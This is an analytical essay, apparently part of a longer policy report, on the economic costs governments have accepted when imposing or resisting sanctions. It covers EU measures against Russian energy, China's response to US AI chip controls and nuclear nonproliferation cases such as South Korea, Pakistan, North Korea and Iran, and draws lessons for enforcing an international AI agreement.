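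Some forms of support worked against the sanctions. Simply capping the price of gas encourages people to burn more of it, so the country must buy more. Germany's "gas price brake" of 2023 avoided most of this. Households paid a reduced price for 80% of their earlier consumption and the full market price for the rest, so they still saved money by turning the heating down. A coalition that expected to lose Chinese electronics or minerals could design its support in the same way, but it could not count on a price subsidy to supply parts that were unavailable.

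### What voters said they would bear

The answers depended heavily on the wording. In March 2022, pollsters for the German broadcaster ZDF asked whether Germany should stop importing Russian oil and gas even if this caused supply problems. About 55% said yes and 39% no. In April they added a middle option of reducing imports without stopping them immediately. Only about 28% chose an immediate stop, while 54% chose the middle option, which was close to what the government was doing. Many people who seemed ready for a sacrifice in March may only have wanted the government to do something.

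In the European Parliament's survey that spring, 59% of people across the EU chose defending common values such as freedom and democracy, even if it affected prices and the cost of living, over keeping those costs down at the expense of those values. The second option drew 39%. In a ZDF poll in July, after Russia had cut the flow through Nord Stream 1, 70% of Germans wanted to keep supporting Ukraine even if that meant high energy prices, while 22% did not.

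The longest series comes from the European Commission's Eurobarometer surveys, but its question is the weakest because it did not mention any cost. Agreement with economic sanctions on Russia fell from 80% in April 2022 to 74% in early 2023 and 72% by mid-2023.

 

Support fell by only eight points through the worst of the price shock. But the subsidies had shielded respondents from some of the loss, so the series doesn't show whether support would have survived if they had borne all of it. None of these questions specified an amount of money or a number of years.

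Americans gave similar answers at first. In a Quinnipiac poll in March 2022, 71% supported a ban on Russian oil even if it meant higher gasoline prices, and 22% opposed it. The United States bought little oil from Russia, so its ban, announced the next day, burdened Americans much less than an embargo would have burdened Germans.

### What the sanctions achieved

Europe bore these losses, but Russia did not comply. American and European officials briefly hoped in March 2022 that economic pain would turn tycoons and protesters against Putin, but within days they were preparing for a long conflict. By spring, Drezner writes, they were describing the sanctions as a means of denial, intended to weaken Russia's army and economy.

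The sanctions were moderately effective at denying Russia goods. Russia obtained fewer imported chips and machine tools than before the war, though many still arrived from China and through third countries. Iran and North Korea supplied drones and shells. Forecasters had expected the Russian economy to shrink by 10% to 15% in the first year, but it shrank by about 2%, partly because Russia still had oil revenue, including from Europe. European governments postponed the sanctions that would have hurt Russia most, which would also have hurt Europe most.

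### The gas ban becomes law

The EU banned Russian gas in January 2026, almost four years after the invasion. The European Parliament's *Phasing out Russian natural gas imports* gives the dates. The ban on gas under short-term contracts began on 25 April 2026 for LNG and on 17 June for pipeline gas. Long-term contracts have until 1 January 2027 for LNG and until the autumn of 2027 for pipeline gas. Companies that break the rules face maximum fines of at least €40 million. If an emergency seriously threatens supply, the Commission can suspend the ban for up to four weeks.

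Lawmakers passed the ban on Russian gas once they expected it to cost little. The European Union's own assessment was that a gradual phase-out was likely to have a "limited impact on energy prices". Imports had already fallen steeply, though Russia still earned €15 billion from gas sales to Europe in 2024. The ban is therefore stronger evidence of Europe's persistence than of its willingness to bear large losses.

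The other feature is the gas ban's legal form. EU sanctions need every member state's agreement and must be renewed regularly, so a single government can block them. Agence Europe's *European ministers approve regulation for definitive end to Russian gas imports* notes that ministers instead passed the gas ban as an ordinary regulation, a choice several countries questioned. Hungary and Slovakia voted against it but could not block it. If each member of a coalition enforcing an AI agreement could veto the next round of sanctions, a violator would need to win over only one of them to stop it.

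European buyers bought more Russian gas while they still could. Euronews' *Russian gas imports rise despite EU phase-out* (2026) reported higher imports by July, and Euronews' *EU spends €10.2 billion on Russian Arctic gas ahead of import ban* (2026) put the year's bill for Arctic LNG at about 0.05% of the EU's GDP. Seventeen cargoes from the Yamal plant were due at European ports in November, up from 10 in October.

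### Easing under the oil shock of 2026

The war with Iran that began in February 2026 raised oil prices sharply, and the United States eased its sanctions on Russia within weeks. In March it issued a 30-day licence for Russian oil already at sea. Fortune's *U.S. extends waiver on Russian oil sanctions to ease Iran war shortages* (2026) reports that the Treasury extended the licence in April, days after Scott Bessent had ruled that out. The Treasury extended it again in May and let it lapse on 17 June, once oil was moving through the Strait of Hormuz. The Moscow Times' *White House Allows Russian Oil Sanctions Waiver to Expire for Third Time* (2026) quotes Trump's explanation: "obviously we're not looking to impede the oil".

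The United States eased sanctions further on 9 October, suspending those on Russian diesel until April 2027 after Trump said Putin had agreed to release up to 4.8 million tonnes (Ship & Bunker's *US Lifts Sanctions on Russian Diesel for Six Months After Trump-Putin Call*). PBS News' *Trump strikes deal with Putin for Russian diesel* (2026) describes the agreement as an attempt to address high fuel prices before the midterm elections. European officials estimated that the diesel would last the United States about ten days. A week later Trump waived new penalties on countries that buy Russian oil and gas, citing the national interest (Enerdata's *Trump waives new Russia sanctions citing US national interests*, 2026).

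A government that gives up part of its sanctions for ten days' worth of diesel has little tolerance for that cost. But Trump may also have valued the outcome in Ukraine less than his predecessor did, in which case high prices only hastened a change he was ready to make. He let the sanctions return in June when the shortage eased, which suggests that prices did matter.

The EU and Britain kept their import bans and price caps. On 12 October, EU foreign ministers added more than 1,600 people and organisations to the sanctions list, the largest expansion so far, according to h.ua's *Угода Трампа й Путіна про дизель* (2026). Blacklisting costs the side imposing sanctions very little, so the expansion is weaker evidence of resolve than keeping the oil ban during an oil shock.

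### An invasion and a disputed violation

European governments therefore chose to give up perhaps 0.5% of GDP a year for more than four years, and absorbed a further 1% to 2% at the height of the gas crisis without changing policy. In the two-threshold model, a sender that pays 0.5% of GDP to weaken Russia's war effort by a tenth must value stopping it at 5% of GDP or more. The figure of a tenth is a guess. Germany's refusal of a gas embargo does not set a useful upper limit, because if ministers expected an embargo to cost 6% of GDP and weaken the war effort by another tenth, they would have refused at any stake below 60% of GDP.

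Sanctions over an AI violation would probably start with less support than the sanctions on Russia did. Television showed the invasion of Ukraine every evening, and millions of refugees crossed into the EU. The evidence for a forbidden training run might be electricity records, a whistleblower's account and intelligence that governments would rather not publish. The violator could claim that the project was civilian or that the inspectors had miscounted its chips.

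A closer parallel is 2014, when Russia denied that its soldiers were fighting in eastern Ukraine and European governments, which traded more with Russia than the United States did, resisted heavy sanctions. Drezner notes that they became more willing only after Malaysia Airlines flight 17 was shot down in July. By then the fighting had gone on for months, and 298 people had died on the aircraft. Governments that feared a catastrophe from AI would be trying to act before any comparable event had persuaded the public.

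## How China has responded to the chip restrictions

In the four years since the chip controls began, Chinese companies and officials have replaced some American chips with domestic ones, found ways to keep using American ones despite the controls, and withheld minerals that American factories need. They have not given in, but Washington never specified what concessions it wanted.

### Where China's compute comes from

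Before the American rule of November 2026, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, expected nearly a third of China's advanced compute at the end of 2027 to come from renting data centres overseas and another 7% from smuggling, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026). The Russian technology site ServerNews reports the totals behind these shares as the equivalent of 4.6 million H100s in October 2026 and a projected 8.8 million in 2027, about 65% of it in chips designed in the United States. The table's amounts for legal purchases and for chips designed outside the United States are calculated from these figures, assuming that nearly all the rented chips are American.

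| Source of compute, end of 2027 | Equivalent in H100s | Share |
|---|---|---|
| American chips bought legally | 2.3 million | 26% |
| Chips rented in data centres abroad | 2.8 million | 32% |
| Smuggled American chips | 0.6 million | 7% |
| Chips of Chinese or other design | 3.1 million | 35% |

Renting would supply 1.8 million of the 4.2 million added after October 2026, or more than two fifths of the growth.

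All of this is uncertain. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated the current total at about 2.8 million, with a 90% chance that it was between 1.8 and 4.8 million. The Institute's 4.6 million is near the top of that range, though the two counts may refer to different months. The Institute also wants Washington to restrict renting, smuggling and legal sales more tightly, so it has some interest in showing that these channels matter.

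### Replacing American chips

The research group Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make about 1.5 million of them in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025. Huawei's most powerful chip, the Ascend 950, performs roughly half as many operations per second as Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. Huawei's 2026 output equals about 880,000 H100s in computing power and Nvidia's about 23 million, so Huawei produces less than 4% as much compute. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* also put the share at 4%, assuming Huawei would make two million chips, and projected that the share would fall to 2% in 2027.

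The main shortage is of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory chips that feed data to the processor. According to Epoch, about 510,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips use foreign memory that the company stockpiled or that smugglers brought in. About a third of these replacement chips therefore depend on parts that the controls were supposed to keep out, and Epoch expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. With only Chinese-made memory, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

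There are some signs of faster progress. The Institute for Progress once expected Huawei to match Nvidia's H200 no earlier than the last quarter of 2027. In September 2026 Huawei said its next training chip would be ready in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule. Chinese chips have also replaced foreign ones more in running models than in training them. DeepSeek trained its v4 model on Nvidia chips but ran it on Huawei's, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026*.

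The Chinese state has spent heavily on domestic chips. Its third national chip fund, launched in May 2024, has $47.5 billion to invest, according to the newsletter AI Central. That is about 0.25% of China's annual GDP, to be paid out over many years. Some provinces reportedly cut electricity prices by up to half for large data centres that use domestic chips. Sinolytics' *China's AI compute centers* reports that new guidelines forbid foreign chips in any data centre with government support and require projects already under way to replace them.

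Beijing also appears to have turned away chips it could have had. Washington approved 879,000 chips for sale, which would provide about as much compute as Huawei's entire production for the year if each were as fast as an H100. Yet H200 shipments stalled. The American testing rules and tariff may have put off some buyers, but *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 note by the research firm Rhodium Group, describes Beijing as trying to forgo American chips to drive self-reliance.

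Huawei's inability to make enough chips is probably a bigger sacrifice for China than the higher price. Epoch assumes that the version of the Ascend 950 with faster memory costs around $20,000. It takes two of them to match one H100 in arithmetic, so the pair would cost around $40,000, while an H100 cost about $31,000 in 2025.

### Smuggled and rented chips

Customs data offer some evidence of chip smuggling, which leaves few records. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* compares the two countries' customs figures for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. The difference would buy about 100,000 H100s at the 2025 price. In March 2026 American authorities arrested a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro and two colleagues over an alleged $2.5 billion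 scheme. According to BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling*, they allegedly sent servers to China through Taiwan and Southeast Asia and used dummy equipment to pass audits. Some of the same servers could be counted in both the trade gap and the alleged scheme.

The investigative group C4ADS (2026) thinks its findings almost certainly understate the volume of diverted chips, because it covered only six months of government records and counted only chips that the documents explicitly mentioned. It notes that Megaspeed, the Singapore company under American scrutiny, imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025. Megaspeed could have diverted at most that amount in those years, and it denies breaking the rules. The Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian entities on the trade blacklist on 23 November 2026.

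Chinese companies have rented chips on a larger scale and, until that month, mostly legally. Alibaba and ByteDance moved training to rented chips abroad, which a Singapore data-centre executive described to TechSpot as "an obvious choice". American officials began mapping the practice in August, after the Chinese model Kimi K3 drew attention to it (Stanciuc (2026), in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*).

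Estimates of how much renting cloud compute adds to China's computing power differ by a factor of two. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, calculated that renting even a modest share of American cloud compute could be raising China's total by over 60%. The Institute's figures for 2026 imply an increase of 28%, with 1 million H100 equivalents rented on top of 3.6 million from other sources.

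Rented chips are also the easiest to take away. If China broke an AI agreement, other governments could cut off its companies' access to chips in Malaysia within days, but not to chips already in China. Chinese companies can still rent capacity in the United States under the new rule, according to Stan (2026), in *China weighs response to US chip curbs before Trump summit*. Washington could cut off that access directly. A government preparing to defy other countries over a training run would not want a third of its compute where they could cut it off. But companies, rather than the government, chose to rent these chips, and they wanted good chips quickly.

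Rhodium estimates that the American lead in compute in 2027 would be 12 to 1 instead of 6 to 1 if Washington enforced its controls on renting and smuggling and withdrew the H200 licenses. With American compute unchanged, that would halve China's compute, but not necessarily its progress. By the Institute's count, the United States already has about 16 times as much compute for training as China, yet the best Chinese models are only about six and a half months behind, partly because of distillation. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, suggests that the lag could grow to nine months. So even these measures might extend the American lead by only a few months.

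### Withholding minerals

In December 2024, after the Biden administration widened its chip controls, China retaliated with its first export ban aimed specifically at the United States. The Chinese commerce ministry barred exports of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, to American military users. It also stopped nearly all sales to the United States of dual-use items related to gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials, and tightened checks on graphite. China produces 99% of the world's primary gallium, which chipmakers and weapons manufacturers both need.

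In April 2025, days after Donald Trump announced steep tariffs, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets made from them. In October, ten days after Washington extended its trade blacklist to subsidiaries of listed companies, China announced controls on more rare earths and on some foreign products that contain small amounts of them. The Straits Times credits the mineral controls with helping to make Washington back down in that year's trade war.

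Trump and Xi Jinping then agreed to a truce in Busan, South Korea. China postponed the October measures, and in November 2025 it suspended the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony sales until 27 November 2026. But it kept the April licensing rules and, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026), the ban on sales to military users. American officials have since complained that rare-earth magnets arrive too slowly.

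These controls cost China little in lost sales. It earns perhaps a few billion dollars a year from rare earths and their magnets, or around 0.02% of its GDP, and less from gallium. The controls are therefore no better evidence of high stakes than the American chip controls, which also cost the United States little. Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard, High Fence* describes the result as a two-way contest of leverage. China would lose more later, because each interruption in supply gives foreign buyers more reason to pay for mines and refineries elsewhere.

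### No demand to accept or refuse

China has made no concession on AI itself. In the Busan truce, both governments paused recent measures against each other, and neither promised to train smaller models. The chip controls never required China to take any specific action, so the lack of a concession does not show that Chinese leaders value AI too much to yield.

American officials did not present the chip restrictions that way. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) quotes Jake Sullivan, Joe Biden's national security adviser, as saying that the purpose of export controls in general is to "impose costs on adversaries, and even over time degrade their battlefield capabilities". CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that the chip controls are really about advanced AI and the compute it requires. If the aim is for China to have less compute, China can comply only by ceasing to compete in advanced AI.

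If a target can do nothing to have sanctions lifted, it will carry on as readily with a stake of 0.5 as with one of 20. China's four years under the chip controls show that it can endure them, but they are very little evidence of what it would do if a coalition offered to lift severe sanctions in return for shutting down one illegal training run.

### The restraint of November 2026

China's choice of whether to retaliate is more informative, because retaliating would have risked a truce it values. The truce depended on an unwritten bargain that Washington would hold off on new technology controls and China would keep exporting minerals. When the United States restricted rented compute on 16 November, Beijing said the move had broken the leaders' understandings. The commerce ministry warned, "If the US persists, China will take countermeasures", but also asked for talks (Stanciuc (2026), in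 *China warns US of countermeasures over new AI chip remote access curbs*).

Beijing could have carried out the threat simply by letting the suspension of the mineral ban expire on 27 November. Instead, on 24 November it extended the suspension to 27 January 2027, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). Shortly afterwards, a subsidiary of China Southern Airlines announced an order for 50 Boeing jets.

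A rough calculation shows why this is surprising if Chinese leaders believe that AI will decide who dominates. Suppose that rented compute supports a third of China's AI programme, and that ending the truce would cost China 0.5% of GDP in lost exports. At a stake of 20% of GDP, the third at risk is worth 6.7% of GDP, so retaliation makes sense if it has at least a one in thirteen chance of getting the rule withdrawn. At a stake of 3%, it needs a 50% chance. At a stake of 1%, it is never worthwhile. Mineral controls had helped to change Washington's position only a year before, so Chinese officials are unlikely to have thought their chances were negligible.

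The restraint thus fits a government that wants both AI and stable trade, and will not pursue one regardless of the damage to the other. Xi also has domestic reasons for restraint, since he faces a party leadership congress in 2027 and is still purging senior officials. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* finds that Chinese developers are pursuing kinds of progress other than frontier capability, partly because of Beijing's policy focus, which suggests that being first at the frontier is not the only aim.

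But this is moderate evidence at best. The figures of a third and 0.5% are guesses, and Beijing loses little by waiting two months while nobody knows how strictly Washington will enforce the rule. Beijing may also have expected to get more from Trump by waiting than by making threats. Trump had just lobbied Nvidia to bring back Jensen Huang, the best-known opponent of chip controls, and Huang had returned as chief executive. Dennis Wilder, a former CIA official, called this "a huge victory" for the Chinese. He thought Beijing had probably planned the extension before Huang's return but might have announced it early to send Trump a message.

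The extension was also much shorter than the original one-year suspension. The rest of the truce, including tariff relief and the pause on the October rare-earth controls, ends on 10 January, and the extension runs out shortly afterwards. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University told The Straits Times that Beijing "retains a re-escalation switch" in case the next American chip measure goes further.

### Is China buying time?

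Others see the restraint as part of a longer plan, in which China keeps trade calm until it no longer needs American chips. Chang, Arcesati and Hmaidi (2025), in *China’s Drive Toward Self-Reliance in Artificial Intelligence*, find that China is pursuing self-reliance at every level of the technology. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* argues that Beijing plans for the long term and intends to control the hardware its AI runs on. Tech Policy Press' *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America* argues that the controls themselves convinced Chinese officials and companies that self-sufficiency had become necessary.

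The subsidies and the rejected chips support this view, as does Washington's habit of banning a chip and then licensing it, which makes American supply hard to plan around. But China would have to wait a long time. Epoch expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030, and Chinese memory production to be too small to close the gap in total compute by then. A government that thought somebody would win the AI race for good in 2027 or 2028 would gain nothing from self-sufficiency in the 2030s. Waiting makes sense if China's leaders expect a long contest or see no way to win a short one.

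China's response would matter for any future agreement because it is reducing the harm that a later cutoff could do. In Rhodium's scenario of strict enforcement, where Washington has closed every other route to compute, the American lead depends heavily on how fast Chinese chip factories expand. The lead in compute grows to 17 to 1 by 2030 if they expand slowly, but falls to 5 to 1 if they expand quickly.

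## Sanctions against states seeking nuclear weapons

In 1965 Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, then Pakistan's foreign minister, said that if India built a nuclear bomb, Pakistanis would eat grass or leaves, or even go hungry, to get one of their own. Governments have not promised such sacrifices for AI. If some come to think their survival depends on AI, the nearest precedent is the United States' half-century effort to keep other countries from building nuclear weapons, often with economic threats.

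### Threats that work and sanctions that fail

The best-known study of these threats is *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* by Nicholas Miller (2014), a political scientist at Dartmouth College. Miller analysed a worldwide sample of countries from 1950 to 2000, compiled a list of American sanctions over nuclear programmes, and studied South Korea and Taiwan in detail. His 2018 book, *Stopping the Bomb*, added histories of France, Pakistan and Iran. Saunders, Coe and colleagues (2019) report in *Roundtable XI-9*, a set of reviews with Miller's reply, that by the book's count sanctions succeeded against a programme already under way in only three of 22 cases. The failures include South Africa from 1975 to 1982, Pakistan in 1977–78 and North Korea since 2002.

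Miller argues that this rate leaves out most of what the sanctions achieved, because leaders consider the likely punishment before they start a programme. The threat deters them if they believe it and have a lot to lose. He measures what a country has to lose by its trade with the United States, the economic and military aid it receives, and the American troops on its soil. The threat became believable in the late 1970s, after Congress passed laws that cut off aid to countries trading in certain equipment for making bomb fuel. Since then, countries that depend on the United States have been less likely to seek nuclear weapons. Brown University's profile *Nicholas Miller* counts nearly a dozen countries that started programmes between 1960 and 1980 and only a couple that have done so since.

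A successful threat can make sanctions look useless. Suppose ten states value a bomb at 1, 3, 5 and so on up to 19, on the scale used earlier, and each would lose 6 under sanctions. If they all expect sanctions, the three with the lowest stakes never start. The other seven go ahead and hold out, so the sanctions that the sender imposes fail every time. If nobody expects sanctions, all ten start, and sanctions then stop three of them, a success rate of 30%. In both cases, sanctions keep three states from getting the bomb.

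Sanctions can therefore still work once imposed if the target had underestimated them. South Korea and Taiwan started their programmes before Congress passed its laws and did not expect punishment. Iraq and Iran, in Miller's account, expected sanctions from the United States but not from most of the world.

### Other explanations for the decline

Countries that depend on the United States usually have American protection, so they have less need of a bomb. Protection, rather than the threat of sanctions, could therefore explain part of Miller's result. It is probably not the full explanation, because South Korea and Taiwan already had American protection when they started their weapons programs. But the United States also used many other tools against proliferation in the same decades, including alliances, arms transfers, civilian nuclear aid, sabotage and threats of preventive war (Bell et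 al., 2023). No statistical model can fully separate the effects of these tools in so few cases.

The reviewers in the roundtable raise similar doubts. Matthew Fuhrmann suspects that Miller's comparison of the years before and after 1976 partly reflects the effect of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970 and in which most states have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. Miller replies that Libya, Pakistan, South Korea and South Africa all started programmes between 1970 and 1976, when the treaty was already in force. The main exporters of nuclear equipment also began coordinating their controls in the mid-1970s, but Miller argues that these controls applied to everyone, so they can't explain why it was the countries aligned with Washington that no longer started programmes.

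Julia Macdonald points out that Miller mostly infers what governments believed from what they did. Taiwan may have found the American threats credible and continued its nuclear program anyway, because it expected Washington to abandon it or hoped to keep the program secret. Miller concedes that he would have liked more evidence from inside these governments. Andrew Coe thinks the book neglects the Soviet Union, which helped restrain other countries because both superpowers would have been worse off if each had armed its friends with nuclear weapons.

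These objections leave the size of the deterrent effect uncertain, but the effect is probably real, because the change came mainly among the countries that had most to lose. Later events are also consistent with deterrence. The Carnegie Endowment observed in 2023 that Washington had not had to sanction a partner government for seeking nuclear weapons since 1998. Miller (2024), in *The Future of Nuclear Proliferation after the War in Ukraine*, still expects American leverage to restrain allies such as Japan and South Korea. He is less confident about adversaries, who have learned to avoid the dollar and may get help from Russia or China.

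### Seven targets

| Target | Threat its leaders feared most | Dependence on the United States | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, 1970s | North Korea | Very high | Gave up a plutonium plant under threat |
| Taiwan, 1970s and 1980s | China | Very high | Stopped, resumed in secret, stopped again |
| Pakistan, 1970s to 1990s | India | High in the 1980s | Built the bomb |
| India, after 1998 | China and Pakistan | Low | Kept the bomb |
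| Libya, to 2003 | The United States | Low | Gave up its programme |
| North Korea, since 1994 | The United States | Almost none | Froze its programme, then built the bomb |
| Iran, 2006 to 2025 | The United States and Israel | Almost none | Accepted limits, then exceeded them |

Fear alone does not explain these results. South Korea and Taiwan each faced a neighbour that claimed their whole territory, and they had at least as much reason to want a bomb as India did.

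South Korea's programme began after the United States withdrew about 20,000 troops in 1971. President Park Chung-hee arranged to buy a French reprocessing plant, which would have separated plutonium from used reactor fuel. American officials warned that the purchase would endanger loans and export licences for South Korea's power reactors, and eventually the wider relationship. South Korea cancelled the purchase in early 1976, before the United States had carried out any of the larger threats.

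Taiwan began its nuclear weapons programme in the late 1960s, after China's first nuclear test. In 1976 and 1977 the United States threatened to end the nuclear cooperation that Taiwan's electricity supply increasingly depended on, and Taiwan agreed to stop reprocessing. It complied only while it thought it was being watched, and resumed secret work in the 1980s. The United States found out from Chang Hsien-yi, a senior Taiwanese nuclear scientist who was working for the CIA and fled in January 1988. The United States then made Taiwan shut down the research reactor that could have supplied plutonium for weapons.

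These two governments believed that their survival was in danger and still gave up the bomb. In the two-threshold model, their stake was high but the threatened loss was higher, because it included the American protection that the bomb was meant to replace. Trade sanctions alone would probably not have been enough.

Miller's doctoral thesis (2014) uses Taiwan and Pakistan to argue that a credible threat can halt a programme in progress if the target is dependent and did not expect the threat. The argument fits Taiwan better than Pakistan, which acquired nuclear weapons. In *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel Making*, Cleary reviews American efforts during the 1970s in South Korea, Pakistan, Iran and Brazil and thinks optimism about them is misplaced.

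### Pakistan and the war in Afghanistan

Bhutto started Pakistan's weapons programme in January 1972, weeks after the country lost its eastern half in a war with India. The United States cut aid in 1977 over another French reprocessing plant, restored it after France backed out, and cut it again in April 1979 over a secret uranium enrichment plant. Enrichment raises the share of the type of uranium that can sustain a chain reaction, to a few percent for power stations or about 90% for weapons.

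That December, Soviet troops entered Afghanistan, and Washington needed Pakistan as a route for arming the Afghan resistance. Within days, national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski told President Jimmy Carter that the United States could no longer base its policy towards Pakistan on nonproliferation. In 1981 Congress waived its law for six years. The Reagan administration promised Pakistan $3.2 billion in aid over the same period and agreed to sell it 40 F-16 fighters.

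The aid was worth nearly 2% of Pakistan's GDP a year, so the United States gained much more leverage over Pakistan just as it decided not to use that leverage. From 1985 the law required the president to certify each year that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear device. Ronald Reagan and George H. W. Bush certified this every year until 1990, although Miller dates Pakistan's weapons capability to the late 1980s. Bush refused to sign in October 1990, the year after the last Soviet troops left Afghanistan. Pakistan lost its aid and did not receive fighters it had already paid for, but it kept its nuclear programme.

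Nobody can know whether enforcing the law throughout the 1980s would have worked, because the United States never tried it. It might also have failed, given that Pakistan held out after 1990. But by then Pakistan already had the weapon, and a government may give up an unfinished weapon more readily than one it has.

Cutting off aid to Pakistan would have saved the United States money, but Washington refused because it might then have lost a proxy war against the Soviet Union. Estimates of cost tolerance as a percentage of GDP miss this kind of strategic risk. A government might be willing to lose 2% of GDP to enforce an AI agreement and still ignore a violation by a country that hosts its air bases.

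Pakistan was one of several exceptions. In the roundtable, Jayita Sarkar lists others, including Carter's waivers that kept nuclear fuel flowing to India, Washington's neglect of the bomb potential of an Iraqi reactor during the Iran–Iraq war, and its public silence about a suspected nuclear test in the Indian Ocean in 1979. She concludes that the United States opposed proliferation everywhere in principle but case by case in practice. Miller answers that it threatened and punished countries, including its own allies, far more often after 1964 than before. Both can be right, because a policy that the United States usually enforces may still deter most countries. But an exception can lead to further proliferation. Abdul Qadeer Khan, who ran Pakistan's enrichment work, later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

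The American response to India's nuclear tests of May 1998 shows how quickly a state that imposes sanctions may back down over a smaller cost. American law required the president to cut off aid, military sales and bank loans to the Indian government, and the United States opposed lending by international institutions. The World Bank postponed about $865 million in loans. India raised $4.2 billion that August by selling bonds to Indians living abroad, and its economy kept growing.

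Pakistan had answered with its own tests two weeks later, and the same law threatened to end the credits it used to buy American wheat. In July, before a large Pakistani purchase, the Senate voted 98 to 0 to exempt food. President Bill Clinton began waiving other sanctions before the end of the year. His successor, George W. Bush, lifted most of the rest eleven days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when the United States again wanted Pakistan's help in Afghanistan. In 2008 the United States persuaded the other nuclear exporters to let India buy reactors and fuel, largely because it wanted a partner against China.

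A chapter by Rishika Chauhan, described in the Arms Control Association's *Sanctions for Nuclear Disarmament and Non-Proliferation*, distinguishes four purposes of sanctions: demonstrating a response, deterring future acts, constraining a programme, and coercing a change of behaviour. The measures against India demonstrated a response and perhaps warned other states. They barely constrained India, and no one seriously expected them to make it disarm.

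### Whether compliance brings relief

Libya gave up its nuclear programme in December 2003. The United States had embargoed it since 1986, and the United Nations had restricted its air travel and imports of oil equipment in the 1990s over the bombing of an American airliner. Libya needed foreign investment in its oil fields, and its scientists had made little progress in years of work with imported parts, so both the economic pressure and the programme's low value favoured a deal. The American invasion of Iraq that March also frightened Muammar Qaddafi, but he hesitated because he suspected that the American and British governments would disarm him and attack anyway. They spent months reassuring him, and shared intelligence to show him that they already knew most of what he would admit. NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow him in 2011.

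Iraq destroyed its banned weapons after the 1991 Gulf War, but sanctions remained and it never gave inspectors a full account. Saddam Hussein came to believe that the sanctions would stay however much he cooperated, and that his only choice was whether to have inspectors as well. The United States invaded in 2003 in the mistaken belief that his weapons programmes were still active.

CNAS's *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019), also by Miller, argues that such episodes have done more than any lack of resolve to weaken American threats. In the 1970s Washington had to convince other countries that it would punish them for seeking the bomb, but now it has more trouble convincing them that the punishment will end if they comply.

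### North Korea

North Korea froze its plutonium production in 1994 in return for fuel oil, two power reactors and an easing of sanctions. CNAS notes that the United States repeatedly delayed the benefits it had promised, and North Korea secretly began to enrich uranium. The bargain collapsed in 2002. North Korea left the NPT the next year and tested its first bomb in October 2006.

The Security Council imposed what Ford calls increasingly severe sanctions on North Korea between 2006 and 2017. The last rounds were by far the harshest, banning the country's exports of coal, iron, seafood and textiles and capping its imports of refined oil. North Korea's recorded exports fell by about 90% between 2016 and 2018. South Korea's central bank estimates that the North's economy shrank by 3.5% in 2017 and 4.1% in 2018.

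North Korea's nuclear programme kept advancing under sanctions. The country had conducted six nuclear tests by September 2017, the last by far the most powerful, and that year it also first tested missiles able to reach the American mainland. By early 2025 outside experts thought it had about 50 warheads. The sanctions may have slowed the programme somewhat, but they failed to prevent North Korea from building a nuclear arsenal.

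Sanctions did bring North Korea to bargain. It shut its main reactor in 2007 during an earlier round of talks, and in 2018 it suspended tests of nuclear weapons and long-range missiles. At Hanoi in February 2019, Kim Jong Un offered to dismantle the Yongbyon nuclear complex if the Security Council lifted the most damaging sanctions. Donald Trump thought that was too much to give in return. Kim was willing to trade part of his nuclear production for economic relief, but there is no good evidence that he would have given up the weapons he already had. Miller reports that fear of sharing Libya's fate contributed to the failure of Kim's summits with Trump.

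North Korea depended on China for more than nine tenths of its trade. China voted for the sanctions of 2016 and 2017, but it never cut off enough oil or food to endanger the North Korean government, because it feared a collapse on its border more than a nuclear-armed neighbour. A target's dependence on another state makes sanctions more effective only if that state is willing to use it as leverage. Since 2023 North Korea has also sold shells and sent troops to Russia, which in March 2024 vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that monitored the sanctions.

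Ford also finds that governments did almost nothing to discourage others from leaving the NPT as North Korea had. In 2008 South Korea joined the United States in urging all states to end nuclear cooperation with any country that withdrew. An AI agreement with a similar withdrawal clause would let a violator make a prohibited project lawful by giving notice that it was leaving, unless the members had agreed on a penalty for withdrawal.

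### Iran, from the first UN sanctions to their return

Iran provides the best evidence on economic pressure against a programme in progress, because the United States tried it twice with opposite results. The Security Council demanded in 2006 that Iran stop enriching uranium and imposed sanctions that December. These early measures did little economic harm. In 2012 the European Union stopped buying Iranian oil, and the United States threatened to shut foreign banks out of its financial system if they handled payments for that oil.

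Iran's oil exports fell from about 2.5 million barrels a day in 2011 to about 1.1 million in 2013. At $105 a barrel, the drop cost Iran about $54 billion a year, or roughly 9% of GDP. The economy shrank by 4% to 7% in 2012, depending on the estimate. The currency lost more than half its value, and inflation passed 40%.

Meanwhile, Iran expanded its nuclear programme. In 2006 it was running 164 centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium, in a test line. By late 2013 it had installed about 19,000 and could have produced enough material for a bomb within two or three months of deciding to. In June 2013, Iranians elected Hassan Rouhani, who had promised to get sanctions lifted. Iran reached an interim agreement that November and a full one in July 2015.

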